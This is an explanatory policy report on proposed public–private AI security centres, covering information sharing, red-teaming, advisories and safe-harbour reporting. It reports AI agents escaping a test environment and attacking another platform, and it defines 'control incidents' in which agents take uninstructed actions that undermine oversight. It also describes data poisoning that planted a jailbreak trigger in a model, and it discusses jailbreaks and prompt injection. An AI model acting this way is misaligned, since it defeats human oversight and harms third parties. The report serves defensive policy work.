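# Public–private AI security centres: shared testing, safety advisories and protected reporting

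## What such a centre is and what it would do

A public–private AI security centre would be a national body where AI developers, government agencies and outside researchers share what they know about how AI models fail. It would do some or all of four things: maintain a common set of tests, arrange for organisations to attack each other's systems by agreement and share the results, publish warnings, and accept reports of newly found dangers under some legal protection. No country appears to run all four in one body, though parts exist. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC).

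That name comes from cybersecurity, where an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one sector share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other and with government. In 1998 the US government asked operators of critical infrastructure to set up such bodies, and the first opened in 1999. The banking, health care, aviation and water sectors each have one now.

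Some people who work on AI security see an equivalent as a high priority. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society scored the field's possible projects. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. It came sixth for cost-effectiveness, a score that also drew on seven other experts' views of how hard each project would be. The panel was small, and several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI laboratories. They disclose that some of the recommendations could enlarge its market.

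### The four functions

All four functions face the same incentive problem. A firm that discovers a danger pays for the discovery and suffers the embarrassment of admitting the danger, while much of the benefit of telling others goes to its rivals and their customers. So each firm, acting sensibly in its own interest, shares too little.

A shared evaluation suite is a set of test tasks with fixed scoring rules. Developers, government laboratories and academics would supply the tasks, and the centre would hold and run them. Developers would get a result before they release a model, and government would get figures it can compare across firms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that joint testing avoids the blind spots of a single laboratory. A firm that writes its own tests also cannot keep the questions from itself, and a model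 that was trained on the questions will score better than it should. The US standards institute, NIST, began a testbed programme in July 2026 that scores models on sequestered data (test items that the tester holds back from developers), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. In a red-team exchange, each member supplies attackers or the findings of its own attackers. The firm whose model is under attack receives the full results, and the other members receive whatever the two sides agree to pass on. A company can hire its own red team, but that team shares the company's assumptions, and its findings tend to stay inside the company. The nearest thing to a standing exchange is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic,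 Google and Meta. It runs a voluntary sharing arrangement, though Felstead observes that very few details are public. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, says the members exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to get at the models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

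An advisory is a notice that describes a risk, identifies who is affected and recommends action. The centre would write advisories from the reports and test results it holds, mostly for businesses, hospitals and agencies that run models built by others and cannot see the developer's internal work. A developer can warn them only about its own product, and it has a commercial reason to keep quiet because competitors could use a frank warning to win customers.

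The centre's other three functions depend on protected reporting. Developers, users of models and outside researchers would send the centre what they have found, and it would remove identifying details and pass the substance to whoever can act on it. At present this mostly does not happen. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several public databases. Only three accept anonymous reports. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but the survey found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A researcher who finds a flaw in five firms' models therefore has to find each firm's reporting channel and fill in a separate form for each.

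"Reporting" here covers more than regulators usually mean by it. The workshop slides distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a firm formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. A centre could support information sharing without incident reporting, and whether it should do both is one of the main points in dispute.

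### Four kinds of report

People in the field use "vulnerability" and "incident" loosely. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. This loose usage matters because most existing channels accept reports of only some kinds of problems.

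A software vulnerability is a weakness in code that an attacker can exploit and a patch can usually remove. The United States already has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for vulnerabilities that AI systems find in ordinary software. The White House announced it in July 2026, and the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) manage it. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them, removes duplicates and discloses the results through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

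A model flaw is a behaviour of an AI model that makes harm possible, whether or not any code is faulty. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions it should have refused may be running as its programmers wrote it, so there may be no code to patch. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering whether to make this distinction in its incident-response guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

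The third kind of report covers control incidents, which involve AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools). NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency defined the term in October 2026, in guidance for firms that train and test agents. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. The agencies write "SI control incident" because an executive order has told them to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

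Under this definition, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cyber incident it is usually seen as the target. An earlier CISA exercise on AI incidents, for example, dealt with events that endanger the AI system, the systems it enables or the information they hold, SecurityWeek reported. The same event can be both kinds of incident. When an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it caused a control incident for OpenAI and a cyber incident for Hugging Face. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission has also caused a control incident, even though no computer has been broken into.

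The definition covers only "uninstructed" behaviour. The agencies count an agent as instructed if it obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, a trick known as prompt injection, so the definition excludes such events. An executive of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves a blind spot for the organisations that such agents hit. The distinction is defensible in guidance for laboratories, since hijacking and spontaneous misbehaviour need different remedies, but it would work badly for a centre's intake desk. A hospital that finds an agent in its network cannot tell on the first day whether anyone sent it, so the desk would have to accept the report first and classify it later.

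A near miss is an event that did no harm but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. For example, an agent finds a password it was never meant to have, and a monitor stops it before it logs in. Reports of near misses would probably be the hardest for a centre to get, because a near miss has no victim to complain and often leaves no trace outside the company.

### Two meanings of "safe harbour"

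Proposals for a centre nearly always promise a safe harbour, and the phrase covers two different protections for two different groups of people.

A company safe harbour protects a firm that shares information, for example against lawsuits, antitrust claims or public-records requests. The main American one is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015 and easily confused with the agency CISA. It protects firms from liability when they voluntarily share signs of cyberattack and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Felstead notes that its antitrust exemption covers only cybersecurity threats. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that firms may therefore have no antitrust protection when they share information about data poisoning, the corruption of the material from which a model learns. The act is also close to lapsing, since Congress has extended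 it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035.

A researcher safe harbour protects outside testers who act in good faith from legal action or the loss of their accounts. Testers want it because probing a model for failures can easily break the developer's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues call such protection essential. A company safe harbour does not provide it. CISA 2015 may protect a firm that passes on a tester's finding, but it does not stop that firm from closing the tester's account. Designs for a centre can overlook this. *AI Integrity*, for example, proposes an AI-ISAC made up of frontier developers, data-centre operators and national security agencies, and does not list independent researchers as members.

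### One report, from discovery to advisory

Suppose the red team at Alder, an imaginary developer, discovers a way of prompting that makes its model answer requests it should refuse. Nothing about the method seems to depend on how Alder built its model, so the team suspects that rivals' models share the flaw. Alder decides to tell the centre.

At intake, Alder's staff first have to work out what they are reporting. It is a model flaw rather than a matter for Gold Eagle, since no code is faulty, or a control incident, since a person typed the prompts. Existing forms for reporting model flaws range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on that of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, yet most forms identify the model only by name. A common form would fix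 that. The harder obstacle is that Alder's legal department cannot be confident that a way of prompting counts as a cyber threat under CISA 2015. Without that assurance, a written admission that the model's safeguards fail could help a future plaintiff. Officials have begun to discuss similar legal fears among operators of critical infrastructure. In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed how these operators could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

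Next the centre tries the method on other developers' models. It needs their permission, or a researcher safe harbour that covers its own staff, because their terms of use may well forbid such testing. AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop named this as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. If the method succeeds against a rival's model one time in twenty, ten independent attempts will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. The centre would need roughly sixty attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. A negative result therefore means little unless the centre also reports the number of attempts. The centre could not lawfully run some tests at all, such as those of refusals concerning child sexual abuse material, where merely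 possessing the output may be a crime.

If the flaw also appears in three rivals' models, the centre follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed delay. It sends each of the three a private notice that doesn't name Alder, though they may guess the name because there are so few leading developers. The notice could also put a recipient under a duty to report, because the firm would then know of a serious flaw in its model. The workshop slides warn against sharing schemes that trigger such a duty by accident. Antitrust law becomes a concern if the four firms go beyond sharing information and agree to hold back their next models until they have fixed the flaw. That would be an agreement to restrict output, which is among the antitrust concerns that Felstead examines. Nobody knows quite how long the delay before public disclosure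 should be. A software maker can ship a patch and say that the hole is closed, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and the behaviour can return in the next version.

When the delay runs out, the centre publishes an advisory that names the affected models, describes the kind of request that gets through, and recommends interim precautions for their users, such as restricting who has access or adding a second check on the outputs. The advisory leaves out the method, but it is hard to decide how much other detail to include. A hospital's security team needs enough to recognise the attack in its logs, and much of that detail would help someone trying to rebuild it. The centre's own files hold the complete method and a list of the models on which it works. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unrepaired flaws is a target for attackers.

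Alder's report could have stalled at any of these points, and who runs the centre affects most of them. There are four main views on this. Some people think industry should run it, as with the ISACs, because firms hold the knowledge and will speak most freely among themselves. Others prefer government, which can test models with authority and see classified intelligence. A third group wants an independent body that takes reports in confidence and has no power to punish anyone. A fourth wants the law to require firms to report, because they doubt firms will volunteer information that hurts them.

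## The case for a centre run by industry

Supporters of an industry-run centre argue first that firms will tell one another things they would not tell a government. An agency that receives a report may also regulate the firm, and public-records law may oblige it to release the report. A competitor has no such power or obligation, and it will eventually have failures of its own to discuss. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rebuilt its forum with critical infrastructure operators, it left out the old forum's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that Errol Weiss, the health sector's security chief, said industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities.

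Supporters also argue that firms know what is useful. An engineer at a rival laboratory can often tell quickly, without needing the background explained, whether a new attack might work on her own company's model. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that channels for frontier AI risks should favour information people can act on over volume, or the important signals will get lost (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Members who have to read the alerts themselves have good reason to keep them few and short.

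Most people who vouch for these claims run or belong to such bodies, and they offer experience rather than measurements. But that experience is long, as competing banks have shared warnings through their own body since 1999.

### How a mature ISAC works

In 1998, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which covered physical as well as cyber threats and contained the request that led to the ISACs. Financial firms opened the first centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It took on physical threats after the attacks of September 2001 and now has more than 5,000 member firms, with users in 75 countries.

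Banks, credit unions, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and the suppliers of their back-office systems can all join FS-ISAC. It vets each applicant, and members sign agreements to follow its sharing rules. Fees are tiered by industry and by assets or revenue, so the largest firms carry most of the cost. Australia's CI-ISAC, which covers many sectors, publishes its prices. For 2026, an organisation with revenue below $10 million pays $1,500 and one with revenue above $5 billion pays $45,000 for the same core services. FS-ISAC, however, reserves a confidential monthly meeting of security chiefs for members in its upper tiers.

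A member bank that finds a new kind of malicious software on its network can submit the details to FS-ISAC, which alerts the other members through a platform called Share. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the alert does not name the bank. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* describes the sharing as authenticated and, when appropriate, anonymous, which should mean that recipients can trust that a report comes from a genuine member without learning which one. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, and FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* make anonymity the first "cornerstone" of sharing there too, so that subscribers can trust that a submission will pose no competitive threat. The separation supports the case for industry control, because a bank is more likely to describe a failure frankly in a forum that its own supervisor does not attend.

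Analysts then use the submissions to track trends in incidents, write profiles of attackers and brief members on regional calls twice a month. Members can sit on the committees that guide this work and decide the threat level for each region. An automated feed also lets members' security software load the signs of an attack without anyone retyping them.

What a recipient may do with an alert depends on its colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme that the whole cybersecurity field uses. The source chooses the colour. The current version has five markings:

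| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people to whom the source gives it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

FS-ISAC forbids members to pass AMBER or RED information outside the membership. For RED information, FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* also requires the source to specify the audience. In the retail and hospitality sector, RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy* requires recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing information more widely than its colour allows.

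Alder, the imaginary developer that knows of a prompting method that defeats its own safeguards, could use these rules almost unchanged. It could mark the full method RED for named safety teams at a few other laboratories, mark a summary GREEN for companies that run the models, and then let the centre publish a CLEAR notice. The labels don't require Alder to report, but they let it decide how widely each part of the report is shared, which removes one of the better reasons for saying nothing.

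A centre funded by members' dues also does not depend on a yearly decision in Washington, unlike the states' ISAC, which lost its federal funding. But it does depend on its members' willingness to share information. If sharing is voluntary, a firm can read everyone else's alerts for years and submit nothing, which recreates the incentive problem the centre is meant to solve.

### The AI-ISAC that Washington proposed

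The White House's July 2025 plan would put a government department, DHS, in charge of the AI-ISAC, although ISACs are usually industry bodies. DHS would work with the Office of the National Cyber Director and NIST's AI testing centre, then called CAISI and since renamed CAISSI. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

The last substantial news of it dates from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior official at the agency CISA, spoke at an industry conference. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he describes the plan as "a pre-decisional memo" with a couple of different options, and says he knows of no timeline. The officials were still looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. So the question of who should run the centre was open inside the administration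 itself. Andersen also said he wanted to avoid copying what private groups already do, and, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, to get the AI-ISAC right so that industry would not feel a need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. No public announcement of a launch appears to have followed by early December 2026. (A private organisation at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida took the same name in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is not the federal body.)

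Even if the memo goes through, the centre may serve the wrong firms. The plan refers to sharing threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", and *AI Integrity* objects that this covers hospitals, utilities and banks that use AI but leaves out the companies that develop the most advanced models. Developers face attacks that hospitals do not. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Developers train on much of the same public material, so the first to notice a poisoned source could warn the others.

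*AI Integrity* therefore proposes that intelligence flow both ways. Agencies would tell developers which hostile groups are active, which weaknesses those groups are exploiting and when an operation is under way, and developers would supply incident reports and details of new methods of attack. The objection is fair given the plan's wording, but it may not apply to what DHS finally builds. The options were still open in February, and Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help AI companies exchange information about threats. The objection does show a problem with treating "industry" as one party, because the firms that build models and the firms that rely on them want different warnings, and each might prefer that the other did the reporting.

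### Whether a new body is needed at all

Some of the people with the most experience of ISACs would rather not create another one for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing or customised malware, and ISACs are valuable because they look at all the threats to their members together and rank them. The government can already share any intelligence it has about attacks that use AI through processes that ISACs trust. IT-ISAC has forums for AI-related threats, sector centres can tailor warnings to their members, and a national council passes information between the centres.

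Meserole made a similar argument before Congress. He said that strengthening the Forum's own arrangement, the voluntary channels that many developers have with the government, and the established ISACs would be faster and more effective than building institutions from scratch. Both men speak for bodies that a new centre might displace, so their views call for some caution. But the practical point is sound, because trust between security teams takes years to build and a new centre would not start with it.

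The argument is strongest when a criminal uses AI to attack a bank, because the bank's ISAC needs to know about the attack and it hardly matters how the criminal wrote the software. It is much weaker for model flaws and control incidents, in which the AI system itself has gone wrong. Jacob Krell, a security executive, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model uses access it should never have reached, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". A conventional ISAC circulates things like the address of a hostile server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. An agent that misbehaves once in several hundred runs has neither, and the people best placed to recognise the pattern work at other AI developers and are not spread evenly across the water, health and finance ISACs.

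### What the developers have built

Those developers already have a channel, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members all signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks particular to the most advanced AI. By June 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards); threats to models, such as who is attacking them and how they get in; and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to mount cyberattacks or act autonomously.

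The agreement is deliberately narrow, aimed at dangers to national security and public safety. The Forum spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. Before the signing, the Forum had tried out sharing with material that was going to be public anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

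The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* on the first year reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for handling prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, which is close to the shared testing that a national centre would do. However, the update gives no number of exchanges and describes no case in which one firm's warning led another to fix something. An outsider can conclude little more than that the channel exists and that six competitors use it.

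The Forum's small membership makes it harder to report anonymously. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so an unsigned report is hard to trace to one bank, whereas a Forum member can narrow the source to at most five other firms. But six firms can easily notice which of them never contributes, and embarrassment among colleagues may get that firm to share when no rule could.

The Forum sees a role for government, but only by agreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early findings from its red team, and that these exchanges could be informal and continuous. Meserole asked for guidance on which security information firms may share with each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when an agency might have to disclose what a firm told it voluntarily. CISA 2015 settles only some of these questions.

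Telecoms carriers recently showed that a few large rivals will still found such a body without the government in charge. On 19 May 2026 eight American companies, including AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon, announced the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or C2 ISAC. Their security chiefs make up its first board, and it was expected to start work in June. According to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026), they founded it because no single company can see every threat and because AI is making attacks change faster.

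When eight competing carriers set up C2 ISAC, their industry had already shared a centre with government since 1984. That centre was later known as the Communications ISAC, which ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) links to CISA. The carriers say C2 ISAC builds on that work, yet they chose to make it what IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center* calls "private sector-only". The trade association USTelecom told the Senate that C2 ISAC grew out of coordination between the carriers' security chiefs. Rich Baich of AT&T, who chairs the board, told IEEE ComSoc that what matters most is a trusted forum in which "someone can just make a phone call to get an answer". The carriers' willingness to pay for a private centre after four decades with a shared one is decent evidence for the candour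 argument, although C2 ISAC is too new to show whether they use it well.

Eight carriers resemble six AI developers in number and in rivalry, but their calls would cover different subjects. A carrier that reports a break-in describes what a foreign intelligence service did to it, and its rivals have the same enemy, whereas a developer that reports a control incident describes what its own product did. A report on a new capability also shows rivals how far the developer's research has got. Firms that sell their models partly on safety have more to lose from such a call than a phone company does, and the record of the older ISACs offers little evidence of whether AI developers will make it.

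### Who is left outside

Critics say that an industry centre would be a club for large firms, shut to the people who see many of the failures. The Forum's agreement began as one for members only. xAI, which *AI Integrity* counts among the leading developers, was not one of its six members in June 2026. Nor were Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, both of which release open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. (Meta has released such models and is a member, so the club does not exclude that side of the industry completely.)

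The gap matters because some of the danger lies in models that no large developer supervises. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) find the worm more worrying than the better-known escape of OpenAI's agents that summer. They add that developers and users had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. If an AI agent attacks a small business, the first person to notice may be a relative of the owner who looks after the computers and will not belong to any ISAC.

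Supporters of industry control can answer that trust has to start small and can then spread. FS-ISAC began with one country's financial firms and now takes members from small credit unions upwards, with fees based on size. The Frontier Model Forum says it plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. Outsiders can also benefit from public advisories without being members.

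Another industry proposal would also allow much broader participation. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The exchange would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, warn the organisations affected and publish lessons. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says it would treat open and proprietary systems alike, and no single vendor would control the findings. The draft invites independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

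SAFE also tries to prevent members from receiving information without sharing any. Members would agree to report certain events, such as when an AI system breaks into someone else's system or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft gives members 72 hours to tell customers of a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits. These terms are demanding for a voluntary body and may explain some reluctance to join. In August neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted much of the interest.

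The channel that includes most of the leading developers currently has few other members, while the one that would admit nearly everyone lacks two of the developers it most needs. Merging the two channels, or agreeing to pass reports between them, would address much of the complaint made on behalf of small firms and open-weight developers.

Academics and other independent testers are harder to include. They have no product to protect and no budget for dues, and they chiefly want developers to provide a researcher safe harbour. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) contains legal wording that developers can adopt to do so. An industry centre could make that wording a condition of membership, but its members would have to vote to limit their own power to shut out researchers whose findings embarrass them.

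## The case for a centre run by government

Supporters of a government-run centre argue that only the state can combine the secret intelligence developers need with what developers see in their own systems, because only the state collects that intelligence and can decide how much to declassify. For example, an intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service plans to steal a particular laboratory's model, or has tampered with data that several laboratories use for training. An industry centre can pool only what its members know, so it could miss such threats even if members shared information for years.

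They also argue that government testers have no product to sell, so they earn nothing from finding a model safe or dangerous. A developer gains when it finds its own model safe or a rival's model dangerous, so customers have reason to doubt both findings.

Finally, a government can bring rivals together. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Two of the signatories, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, were not members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, in June. Amazon and Microsoft, which were members, did not sign, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting. A president can evidently attract firms that a trade body has not, but an invitation can't make them sign.

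Governments have so far built three kinds of body that could grow into an AI security centre: institutes that test models, a centre inside an intelligence agency, and a hub that coordinates the response to cyberattacks.

### Institutes that test models

The United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. No British law requires developers to let it test models before release, so they do this under voluntary agreements.

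The American counterpart, at NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Early access is valuable because a developer can still fix a dangerous flaw before releasing the model. But the report notes that NIST's agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every leading developer.

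CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI would test, had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

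Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften CAISSI's findings, while others expect that being closer to the president would bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

CAISSI's purpose has also become less clear. The September accord commits the signatories to hire outside auditors, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role this leaves for government testing. One answer is that a developer cannot fire a government tester, whereas it chooses its auditors, can limit what they see and can drop them. Under a voluntary agreement, however, the developer can stop sending models, so a public institute can reach its own conclusions but depends on developers for models to test.

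Even a well-funded institute would have trouble testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. In an older kind of test, testers might have an agent book a flight and then check the booking. But the agent could book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, such as paying with another customer's card. Testers would catch this only by examining every step it took.

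Other countries have also set up institutes, and they divide the four functions differently. Japan placed its AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 2004. The institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming later that year. Japan therefore has testing expertise and a working reporting channel in the same agency, although the channel covers faulty code, not model behaviour.

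Singapore spreads the work across several organisations. Its AI safety institute is at Nanyang Technological University and has helped run joint tests with institutes abroad. In late 2024 the country's media and telecoms regulator organised a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries probed four language models for cultural bias. A separate cybersecurity agency issues warnings.

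In China, a group of research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, largely to give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. The Chinese state compels reporting, at least for software. Since 2021 it has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours.

### A centre inside an intelligence agency

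The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, has had an AI Security Center since 2023. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it as a "focal point" for using foreign intelligence, developing guidelines and assessing risks, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reports that he said the centre would work closely with American industry, national laboratories, academics and selected foreign partners.

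The centre has since become the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page describes its mission as promoting the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. That mission covers a missile manufacturer but generally not a hospital or a bank. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the centre a role in helping industry secure data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this work could include information sharing and joint testing, two functions of an AI security centre.

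Some members of Congress wanted the NSA to do more for outsiders. On 1 May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 4230*, 2024). According to a summary from Warner's office, an AI security centre at the NSA would provide a research test bed for companies and academics, write guidance on "counter-AI" techniques (ways of manipulating an AI system or extracting its secrets), and promote secure adoption of AI.

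The test bed would have helped the academics whom an industry centre has difficulty including. Another congressional bill specified that researchers should get access to the test bed at a subsidised rate, and gave the NSA 90 days after enactment to set up the centre. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, has archived the bill's text.

The Secure AI Act proposed a national AI security centre but left reporting to other bodies. It would have required NIST and CISA to adapt their catalogues of software vulnerabilities, or devise a new process, to track voluntary reports of weaknesses in AI. It also called for a public database of AI security and safety incidents. This separation made sense because few companies would volunteer their failures to an intelligence service, especially one that may have its own uses for an unrepaired flaw. Congress never passed the bill, which AGORA's *Secure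 A.I. Act* (2024) lists as defunct.

### A hub for responding to incidents

CISA already works with companies during cyberattacks through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. To find out how this would work for AI, it held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists three aims: to examine how firms would respond to an AI incident with several stages, what information they could usefully share, and where their plans and the government's fell short. Microsoft and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the exercises, and about 150 specialists from industry, government and other countries took part.

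The second exercise tested a draft of the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to voluntary information sharing that CISA published in January 2025. A firm that follows it describes what happened and how it noticed, identifies the affected AI systems, supplies technical traces of the attack, and marks how widely CISA may share the material. CISA may then check the report against other information, warn organisations that could be attacked next, and work with its partners on a defence. In its announcement, CISA says only that it "may" take these steps, so a firm that reports has no guarantee of hearing anything useful back.

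The playbook would work well if somebody stole Alder's model. It suits Alder's prompting method less well, because the exercises dealt with cyber incidents involving AI systems, and a person who talks a chatbot into a dangerous answer has not broken into a system. A control incident is also a poor fit, because there may be no attacker to trace.

CISA could probably close these gaps by expanding the playbook and hiring people who understand how models fail. That would be easier than building from scratch the relationships it already has with infrastructure companies. The hub's main weakness as a national centre is that it has no laboratory for testing AI models, so it would need CAISSI or the NSA to test whether Alder's method works on a rival's model.

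### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 came closest to joining these pieces together. His administration was worried about models that can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that on the same day, Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

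Section 2(d) of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check reports of them and set priorities for repairs. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any to run the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year.

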